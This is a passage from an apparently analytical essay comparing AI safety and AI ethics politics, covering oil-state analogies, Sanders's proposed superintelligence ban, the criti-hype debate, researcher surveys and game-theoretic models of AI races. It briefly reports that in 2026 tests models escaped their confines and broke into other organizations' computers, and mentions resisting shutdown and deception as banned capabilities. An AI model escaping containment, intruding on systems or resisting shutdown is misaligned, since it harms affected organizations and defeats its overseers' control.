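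The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry's long campaign to sway governments and public opinion as an example of the process they fear. They also cite Leggett's argument that corporate capitalism already works against human flourishing. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, a response to their paper, describes disempowerment as something that happens now, whenever people lose influence over the systems they take part in. Even so, AI that replaces workers could be a real break from these cases. A weak union can still win a strike if its members' absence stops production, but not if production continues without them.

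The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) makes a non-structural argument for continuity, holding that AI helps good and bad actors pursue the goals they have always had. A structural critic would add that some of those actors own the technology, while others can at most rent it.

The two groups also differ over existing democracies. Writers on coups and the intelligence curse treat elections, courts and officials' freedom to refuse orders as protections worth keeping. People whom the Los Angeles police scored as likely offenders have less reason to trust officials' discretion. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say they are not arguing that present institutions are just, and their argument requires only that institutions could become much worse. Structural critics can accept this and still object to a program that only preserves today's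 balance of power. But they also have a reason to help preserve it, since any campaign to abolish prisons or raise wages needs people with enough leverage to win.

Race and empire play little part in these theories. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humans in general, and mention legal discrimination as an example of harm that cultural movements have justified. Drago and Laine divide society into powerful actors and regular people. But the point about security forces has an implication for race. If a government hesitates to harm the population that supplies its soldiers, groups that supply few of them have less protection. Colonial powers exploited this by recruiting soldiers from one group to control another. An army of machines would change less for people controlled this way than for citizens of a country whose soldiers come from every town.

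### What oil states show

The record of oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" implies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

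Neither government needed much of its citizens' money, so the need for taxes can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on the public when they fear losing power. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to the throne in 1970, during a rebellion in the south. This supports the broad theory that people gain when they can threaten a ruler, but counts against any version in which only economic usefulness matters. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can take back benefits once the threat has passed, and that surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless. Omanis also got hospitals but not the right to choose their ruler. Oman therefore fits the milder form of disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say.

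Norway is the best example for defenders of existing democracy. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. A study cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. However, Norway still depends on its people's work for most of its other revenue, so its success doesn't show that a democracy could survive AI that replaced nearly all labor.

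Structural critics would ask why Norway had such institutions when Congo, with far greater mineral wealth, did not. Drago and Laine quote a World Bank passage that attributes Congo's poverty to conflict, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. Structural critics would start earlier, with Belgian rule, which organized the country around extracting rubber and minerals for outsiders. Foreign power also mattered in Oman, where Britain helped Qaboos depose his father and then defeat the rebels. A ruler with foreign money and troops can govern without the consent of many citizens, even when machines have not replaced them.

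In several Gulf monarchies, foreigners do most of the work. The economies would stop without them, but they can't vote, and a government can deport those who strike. Their usefulness hasn't brought them much influence. Citizenship law explains their position better than their usefulness does, and so does the poverty that leads people from South Asia and Africa to accept such terms.

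## The left-wing case for banning superintelligence

Some politicians and writers on the American left accept the structural critics' account of corporate power and share the safety researchers' fear of losing control of AI. The best known is Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who has long campaigned against the political influence of the rich. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

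Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires are making decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy, and that they admit they may lose control of what they are building. He wants a ban as well as higher taxes or stronger unions because taxing a profitable machine does little good if its owners can't control it. And because the decisions rest with a few billionaires, he doesn't trust them to stop. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if it became unsafe, and accuses all three of racing ahead regardless.

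The journalist Garrison Lovely made a socialist case for taking the risk of human extinction from AI seriously in a 2024 cover story for *Jacobin*, an American socialist magazine. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, Lovely recalls friends on the left replying that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. Lovely did not find this reassuring. Anyone who thinks companies will pursue profit whatever the harm should also expect them to take risks with dangerous machines.

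### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. A system would qualify as superintelligence under either a test of general ability or a test of danger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary issued with the announcement, applies the ability test to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Under the danger test, a system qualifies if it could plan and carry out the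 destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The change from matching people to beating them matters because the earlier wording might have outlawed products already on sale. The later wording still depends on which people AI is compared with. Current models outperform an average adult on many written tasks but fall short of experienced professionals in much of their work. The summary does not specify a comparison group, so a regulator or a court might have to choose one.

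The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Regulators could test for these abilities more easily than for superintelligence. But many existing chatbots can deceive people, so the bill, read literally, would ban far more than Casar seems to intend. He has said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs.

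A pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above that level, so the pause would affect every leading developer. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly with weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before releasing a system to the public.

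The cabinet-level department would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

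The bill is populist, but it relies heavily on technocratic governance. An advisory board of AI experts would guide the department, and the sponsors mention no seats for unions or the public. Sanders wants the people to determine humanity's future, but under his bill they would do so mainly by electing the politicians who impose the ban and appoint the regulators.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. On December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that the declaration had no legal effect because only a president can declare a national emergency. According to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares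 National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Sanders admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry". He also complained that states close restaurants that make customers sick, while Congress lets companies build something that might kill everyone.

The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders plans to try again that month, when Democrats will control the Senate. President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight of AI and could veto the bill if both chambers passed it.

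### Data centers and public ownership

Sanders had already proposed a halt to AI data center construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate on March 25 after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. It went to the Commerce Committee and has not become law.

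The moratorium would end only when Congress had met conditions of several kinds and had expressly voted to end it:

- **Safety review:** The federal government would approve AI products before release. It would have to ensure that they were safe and effective and did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- **Labor:** New policies would prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers would have to create union jobs, pay prevailing wages and use apprenticeships.
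- **Communities:** Residents could approve or reject a data center. It could not raise their electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies.

The bill uses a moratorium, mainly on data center construction, as leverage for a much wider program. A company that wanted more computing power would have a reason to stop fighting rules on wages or discrimination. But the company could keep training models in existing data centers, so the moratorium would slow dangerous work without forbidding it. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to discourage companies from moving abroad.

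The superintelligence ban is much narrower than the earlier bill. Its sponsors' summary contains no conditions on wages, electricity bills or local consent, although it does include seeking a treaty, which the earlier bill did not. The two bills would work best together, since neither alone addresses both tenants' higher electricity bills and the risk of extinction.

A third proposal fits less comfortably with the case for a ban. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the bill as a way to give Americans control over AI. Public owners might vote for caution, but the government would also profit from the companies' growth, which could make it less willing to keep them paused.

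### Criti-hype

Other critics of the AI industry think Sanders has fallen for its publicity. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology studies, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product will transform the world repeats the seller's main claim, even while condemning the product.

*Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney 2025) applies this criticism to Sanders. It appeared in the newsletter of the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, and it examines a report by Sanders's Senate committee staff predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. The staff used ChatGPT to produce the analysis and quoted forecasts from Amodei, Elon Musk and the consulting firm McKinsey, but did not interview workers whose jobs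 were at risk. Muldowney supports many of the report's remedies, including a 32-hour week, profit-sharing and a doubling of union membership, but objects that a senator known for defending workers relied on a chatbot and employers to describe workers' future.

The moratorium bill is open to a similar complaint. Its opening list of warnings names Geoffrey Hinton and nine people who founded or run large companies. The bill gives the net worth of five of the nine, presumably to show who holds power, but still cites their predictions as evidence of what AI will do.

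In the May 2026 podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discuss a panel on extinction that Sanders held with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, argues that such panels attribute agency to an imagined machine and so hide the people who build, sell and profit from it. She says that nobody speaks of nuclear weapons as if they made their own decisions. Maréchal also thinks progressives are allying with effective altruists partly because both groups oppose the "tech right" and partly because effective altruists fund election campaigns, fellowships and think tanks.

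Maréchal's first point is a fair warning about language but a weak objection to Sanders's ban, which would imprison people and dissolve companies. Bender also doubts the comparison with nuclear treaties, because governments would be making promises about private companies rather than their own weapons. But the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to forbid private individuals and firms from making chemical weapons.

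### Weak systems and useful alarm

The charge of criti-hype combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that AI systems are too weak to justify the alarm. Bender describes AI agents as text-extruding machines connected to other software so that they take random actions in the world. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat.

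What AI could do by late 2026 contradicts the claim that it is weak. Models were solving mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades and carrying out long software projects with little help. In tests that year, models from several companies escaped their intended confines and broke into other organizations' computers. Even if Seymour's philosophical point is correct, it offers little comfort, because a system doesn't need an inner life to pursue a task in ways its makers did not intend. "Elaborate autocomplete" is no longer a sufficient answer, though none of this proves that anyone will soon build superintelligence or that it would escape control.

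The other claim is that alarm benefits the companies, which could be true however capable their systems are. Seymour accepts that the worried employees believe what they say. He argues that the danger itself becomes a reason to build the technology, because conscientious people feel they must build it before reckless people do. OpenAI, one of the companies now racing, is good evidence for this, since its founding in 2015 was justified partly by fear of what Google might do with DeepMind.

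Evidence that alarm about extinction raises sales or investment is harder to find. Investors may invest for the expected profits and ignore the warnings. A convincing study would have to separate the effect of warnings from that of new products, or show that companies planned their warnings as marketing. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* describes a more direct benefit to employers, who use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and harder work. But this involves alarm about jobs, and warnings of human extinction would hardly help an employer in a wage dispute.

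Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, like California's vetoed SB 1047, makes it harder to dismiss all warnings about AI as marketing. As long as Congress is unlikely to pass a ban, talk of one may be harmless to AI companies, or even flattering. If the companies benefit only from the talk, they will probably fight the ban once it has a serious chance of passing.

In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips replies to the critics from within the left. Phillips accepts that the technology industry has a record of false promises, but points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does come. Many of those calling for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers with no obvious interest in selling AI. For example, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to banks. Phillips wants organized labor and state regulation to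 confront the danger together.

This is a good answer to the charge that concern about AI is only industry publicity. It is weaker support for a ban on superintelligence, because someone can worry about cyberattacks on banks without expecting machines to take over the world. Phillips draws the same distinction, arguing that AI could be far more dangerous than the skeptics admit even if extinction is unlikely.

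*Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that critics' real objection is to the political projects AI serves. Calling AI hype is instead a claim about whether it works. Like the AI Now Institute's case against the industry, the political objection doesn't depend on AI being weak.

### What a ban would give up

ITIF, an American think tank on science and technology policy, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices, while the worst risks remain speculative. It adds that China would continue development, so an American ban would give China the lead without removing the danger.

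Losing the benefits of superintelligence is a serious drawback of a ban, and Sanders overlooks it in preferring to be safe rather than sorry. If a banned system would have found a cure for a common cancer ten years sooner, people would die because of the ban. Some research could continue, since specialized programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need far less computing power than the bill's threshold. But a ban would prevent any discoveries that only a superintelligent system could make.

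It would also do so permanently. The moratorium bill quotes an appeal by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a prohibition that could end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A prohibition of that kind would give up less if researchers solved the problem of control. Sanders and Casar could reply that a later Congress can repeal any law, and that companies could lobby over a condition written in advance.

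ITIF is right that a ban in one country would leave the world exposed to superintelligence built in another, such as China, which is why the bill calls for international agreements. But if nobody can control superintelligence, building it first would not be an advantage. ITIF's argument is stronger for advanced AI that people can control, because a country that paused developing it could fall behind in medicine, industry and defense.

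### A fragile coalition

Sanders's program depends on people who don't share all his fears. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* in April 2026 that AI safety advocates were very junior partners in the movement against AI. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium, Sanders spoke at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe surveillance, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expects Sanders to hand her leadership of the populist left and doubts that it will remain concerned about extinction. Labor and environmental groups also have more members and larger lobbies than AI safety groups, so their demands are likely to prevail when the movement has to choose.

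The left and its AI safety partners have already clashed. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a North Carolina congressional primary in which Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political action committee led by an AI safety advocate backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. The labor writer Brian Merchant said that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienated some people on the labor left. But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in 2024, so unions don't always avoid the issue.

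Casar sponsored the ban five months after Hashim's article, which suggests that the position has some support beyond Sanders. In a *Politico* poll cited by Giella, about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll doesn't measure how many people would vote on the issue, and opposition to a data center is easier to organize because residents know where it will be built. But some of those residents might drop their objections if a developer promised cheap electricity and union jobs, while people who feared extinction would still want construction to stop.

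## How well the two political profiles fit the people in each field

Sanders distrusts corporate power and also fears extinction, so he fits neither field's usual political profile. The profiles come mostly from books, essays and campaigns by people who are unusually willing to state their politics. Surveys give some idea of what other people in AI safety believe, but much less of an idea of what others in AI ethics believe.

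### Surveys of political views

The effective altruism movement has asked about politics in most of its surveys since 2014. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9% chose the center, 7.3% called themselves libertarians, and 4.5% were on the right or center-right. Earlier surveys also found a large majority on the left. Within that majority, the balance has moved toward the center, partly because some people changed their label. Of 228 people who chose "left" in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 61 had switched to "center-left".

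Effective altruists are an imperfect stand-in for people in AI safety. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents gave the highest priority to AI risks and to global health and poverty, so the sample mixes people who worry about AI with people who focus mainly on helping the poor. The sample may also not represent the movement well, since nobody knows the movement's true makeup and less involved people probably answer less often.

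AE Studio, which works on AI alignment, surveyed safety researchers more directly in 2024. It posted questionnaires on two online forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers replied, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% of the respondents helped lead an alignment organization. About 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment answered a second questionnaire.

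LessWrong, one of the two forums, is the rationalists' main meeting place. In 2024, 279 people answered its unofficial census, only 15% of whom worked in AI. Among the 258 who gave a political label, 36% were liberals, 28% libertarians and 18% social democrats. Two years earlier, according to *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest group at 34%, ahead of liberals at 27%. The change may mean little, because there were so few respondents and all of them were volunteers. The organizer planned to keep a newer round, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, open until January 2026.

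For comparison, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers who had published in leading AI venues to place themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. Most of these researchers belong to neither field. A sample of the American public answered the same question.

| Group | Respondents | Left of center | Right of center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% |
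| Effective altruists outside technical alignment | about 250 | 80% | 1% |
| Alignment researchers | about 125 | 55% | 3% |
| LessWrong users | 258 | 62% | 6% |
| AI researchers in general | 459 | 70% | 16% |
| American public | 742 | 44% | 37% |

The LessWrong row counts liberals, social democrats, greens and socialists as left of center, and conservatives and reactionaries as right of center. AE Studio's respondents described themselves as progressive or conservative. Question wording affects the answers a lot. In YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll of 3,288 American adults in late 2024, which used labels such as "center-left" instead of numbers, only 26% placed themselves left of center. Small gaps between rows therefore mean little, but wording can hardly explain why conservatives are so rare in the first four rows. AI researchers in general are also on the left, though mostly near the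 center. About 13% chose 0 or 1 on the scale, compared with 20% of the public.

If people in AI ethics are also mostly on the left, as their writing suggests, the disagreement between the two fields is at least as much within the left and center as between left and right. The usual left-right scale measures such a disagreement poorly. Two people who want public health care and higher taxes on the rich might both place themselves at 2, even if one trusts a regulator staffed by specialists to keep dangerous models off the market and the other expects that regulator to serve the industry unless workers and residents can overrule it.

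AE Studio also measured how much effective altruists and alignment researchers valued tradition, compassion and liberty. Neither group cared much about tradition. Effective altruists put more weight on compassion, while alignment researchers leaned toward liberty. This leaning, along with the many libertarians on LessWrong, is the clearest political difference between the people closest to AI safety research and the wider effective altruism movement. It doesn't fit well with the picture of AI safety as a field devoted to expert rule. But roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development, which would probably require a lot of government intervention.

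The longtermist part of the profile also fits less well than people often assume. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, and they viewed the movement's shift toward longtermism slightly negatively. Yet they expected other effective altruists to put AI risk first and to welcome the shift. The low rating for AI risk partly reflects the sample, which left out technical alignment researchers. The mistaken predictions are harder to dismiss, and if members overestimate how longtermist their own movement is, outsiders may easily do the same.

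### Confrontation in research papers

Published research contains much less hostility than the public quarrel of 2023 suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Of the 3,536 papers with a full text available, 95.4% scored below 3 on both measures and were classed as disengaged.

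Only 163 papers remained. Of these, 72 combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's arguments in any depth, and 59 combined the concerns and discussed those arguments in depth. The other 32 were confrontational, meaning that they discussed the other field's positions but made little attempt to combine the two. Of the confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics (1.48% of that field's papers) and 6 from AI safety (0.34%). Some of the ethics papers argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Others made the familiar argument that such fears distract from present harms.

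The imbalance fits Häggström's impression that demands for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers were confrontational, so the imbalance persists there too. But even the most engaged papers seldom reject what the other field proposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model record what the 163 papers said about particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 judgments it recorded, 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions, and fewer than 2% were objections.

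The exact counts are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the first model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Initial agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons seemed good, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are therefore not an independent check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not test the second model's judgments against a human reader's.

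"Disengaged" is also a harsher word than the scores justify. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but a low score doesn't show that researchers refused to do so. A paper on making a robot's controller more reliable would count as disengaged because its subject gave the researchers no reason to mention AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study doesn't measure political views. They explicitly leave out the fields' moral and political philosophies, which they think would require sociological and anthropological fieldwork. They warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist or that researchers in AI ethics detest utilitarianism. A researcher may have strong views about capitalism but never have reason to put them in a conference paper, and the study also omits social media and the forums where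 much of the political argument takes place.

Politics may enter through the question of how to teach an AI system human values. About a third of the confrontational papers dealt with this question, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some of the confrontational papers expressed doubt that anyone could combine the values of people who disagree into a single target for a machine. This objection is partly political, because somebody has to decide whose values count.

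### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study the division between the fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for words typical of either field, then had a language model remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified people as purely safety or purely ethics if all the matching words in their papers came from one field's list, and as mixed otherwise. Their main network covered the 4,564 people with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

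In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The share was 73.5% for safety alone and 68.2% for ethics alone. Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of pairs of researchers from different fields who were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Both results indicate that the fields are more separate than chance would produce.

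The study also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled field labels. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the research network as a whole, in which a few people write with many others.

The fields also overlap more than the main figure implies. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed, 27% were purely safety and 22% were purely ethics. The test for being mixed was easy to pass, since it required only one matching word from the other field's list. Still, many researchers at least touch on both subjects, even if they seldom write with specialists from the other side.

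Co-authorship patterns are not evidence of political disagreement, because researchers usually write with people who work nearby, use the same methods and draw on the same grants. A computer scientist who tests models for deception may never meet a sociologist who interviews data workers, even if they support the same party. Co-authors can also disagree about politics, particularly when their subject is technical.

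Roytburg and Miller's comparisons with randomized networks cannot show whether ordinary specialization explains the gap between safety and ethics, because real specialties are never random. A better comparison would be with two areas of AI that have no political quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition. If researchers in those areas were just as separate, specialization could explain the gap. Silva and Oduro's counts of racial harm in abstracts measure what researchers write about, so they don't measure how those researchers vote.

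### People who do not fit

The most obvious exceptions in AI safety are people who reject consequentialism, the field's usual moral theory. Among the 267 LessWrong users who answered a question about ethics, 62% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. About 15% favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 8% favored deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. A deontologist can object to a dangerous AI project by arguing that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent. This objection requires no estimate of future lives, and a promise of great benefits would not refute it.

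Socialists are rarer. The census included seven socialists and three communists, together about 4% of those who gave a political label. Lovely came to worry about extinction through a socialist view of companies. Someone who started with that worry could also become more hostile to capitalism after watching companies break their safety promises.

Many people in AI ethics are not revolutionaries. In her research, Chouldechova looks for fairer ways to use risk scores and does not call for abolishing prisons. Others audit hiring software or write documentation standards, and may accept capitalism if the law restrains it. Some work in the industry. *Decolonial AI* had three authors, two of whom were at DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh, who studies both fields, holds posts at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University. An employer doesn't determine a person's politics, but these cases show that a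 researcher can criticize corporate power while working for a large company.

These examples show that the profiles have exceptions, but not how common the exceptions are. Some evidence supports describing people in AI safety as mostly consequentialist, at least among rationalists. The claim that most people in AI ethics hold a structural critique is based on prominent books and essays, which may not be typical of the field.

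### What a survey of both fields could settle

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe research on the AI ethics community as "largely lacking" and consider the work on AI safety incomplete. The most useful addition would be a survey of both fields that used the same political questions. Researchers could draw names at random from each field's published authors instead of relying on volunteers from forums. With 500 replies from each field, the margin of error for any percentage would be about four points, if the people who replied resembled those who did not.

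The questions would have to go beyond left and right. Respondents could say whether they attribute a given harm mainly to ownership, racism, competition or poor design, and whether they would trust a panel of specialists to decide what to do about it. They could also predict the other field's answers, as AE Studio's respondents did for their own communities. Comparing those predictions with the actual answers would show how much of the quarrel comes from real differences and how much from false beliefs about the other side.

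The survey should also record each person's training, employer and country. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wonder whether some of the tension between the two fields comes from the different disciplines they draw on. If computer scientists and sociologists gave different political answers, but each group's answers differed little between the two fields, much of the apparent political divide would be between disciplines. If people with the same training still differed by field, the case for two distinct political outlooks would be much stronger.

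## Why companies race: coordination failure or capitalism

Most people in both fields accept that AI companies are racing one another and that the race leads them to cut corners, but they disagree about the cause. People in AI safety usually blame a coordination failure, in which each party acts reasonably on its own but all end up worse off than if they had agreed to cooperate. Structural critics more often blame capitalism, because private owners profit from speed while other people bear much of the risk.

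### Moloch

The best-known version of the coordination account is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read by rationalists. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for the destructive side of modern civilization. Alexander uses it for the incentives that keep people in a situation they all hate.

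One of his examples, retold in a reply by the blogger Nintil, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each pollutes the lake, which costs every farm $1 a month. With 1,000 polluters, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then disconnects the filter earns $999, while the rest fall to $699. The others notice and disconnect theirs too, until nobody earns anything again.

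Alexander finds the same pattern wherever competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who give it up pull ahead, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end nobody has an edge, and what they gave up is lost. For example, a clothing manufacturer may want to pay better wages but can't if rivals would undercut its prices. Capitalism is therefore a large part of what Alexander means by Moloch, but the pattern also appears in arms races between governments, among cancer cells, and among rats that overrun an island, none of which requires capitalism. On this view, a new economic system would have the same problem unless it was better at enforcing agreements.

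The essay also contains a reason to join the race. Alexander doubts that human institutions can restrain such competition forever, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress every rival. Someone who agrees, and who trusts one laboratory more than its competitors, may conclude that this laboratory should build that superintelligence first.

### A race between two companies

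Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to develop slowly, with careful testing, or to race. The table lists each company's payoff from each outcome, with the first company's payoff first.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| First company races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and a higher number means a better outcome for the company. If the second company slows, the first gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If the second races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for the first company either way, and the second is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it unless somebody can enforce the promise, because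 each company would still gain by breaking it.

Nintil objects that people escape such traps much more often than Alexander implies. Most rivals deal with each other repeatedly, and they develop norms, merge, or care somewhat about one another. PayPal and X.com, for example, exhausted themselves competing over online payments until they merged in 2000. Countries have not generally competed to abolish their pollution rules, and the world's nuclear stockpile has shrunk.

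Suppose the two companies play the game repeatedly, and each slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Two cafés on the same street easily meet that condition. AI companies may not if they expect the first to build superintelligence to win permanently, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

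In this game, a company would have to value its rival's payoff at a third of its own before slowing became the better choice. That is more concern for others than Nintil suggests, since he thinks it could be enough to assume that people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. A merger would work at once, because a single owner would prefer a total payoff of 8 to one of 6 or 4. But it would concentrate power, and antitrust law might forbid it, along with any agreement to slow down.

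### Knowing where rivals stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster. The model includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0, a team doesn't mind at all, and at 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

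The most surprising result is that information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, each balances its chance of winning against the chance that its AI will be safe. Both choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose both teams know who is ahead and by how much, and the lead is 0.1. If the leader takes precautions of 0.5, the follower can win by taking slightly less than 0.4. The leader can prevent any such move only by cutting its own precautions to 0.1, which raises the risk of disaster to 90%. A team with a longer lead can take more precautions. But the average lead is one-third, so the average risk is 67%, higher than when the teams knew nothing.

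More teams make matters worse. With five teams and no information about capabilities, each would take precautions of only 0.2. Less enmity helps a great deal. If the original two teams had half as much, both would take full precautions as long as neither knew either team's capabilities.

### When companies can slow down without government

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team decides once, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore study a race that unfolds over time and ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

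In the model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed between the two. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever could happen at any time, and it may become more likely as AI gets further ahead. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but they rise if both advance together. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety does.

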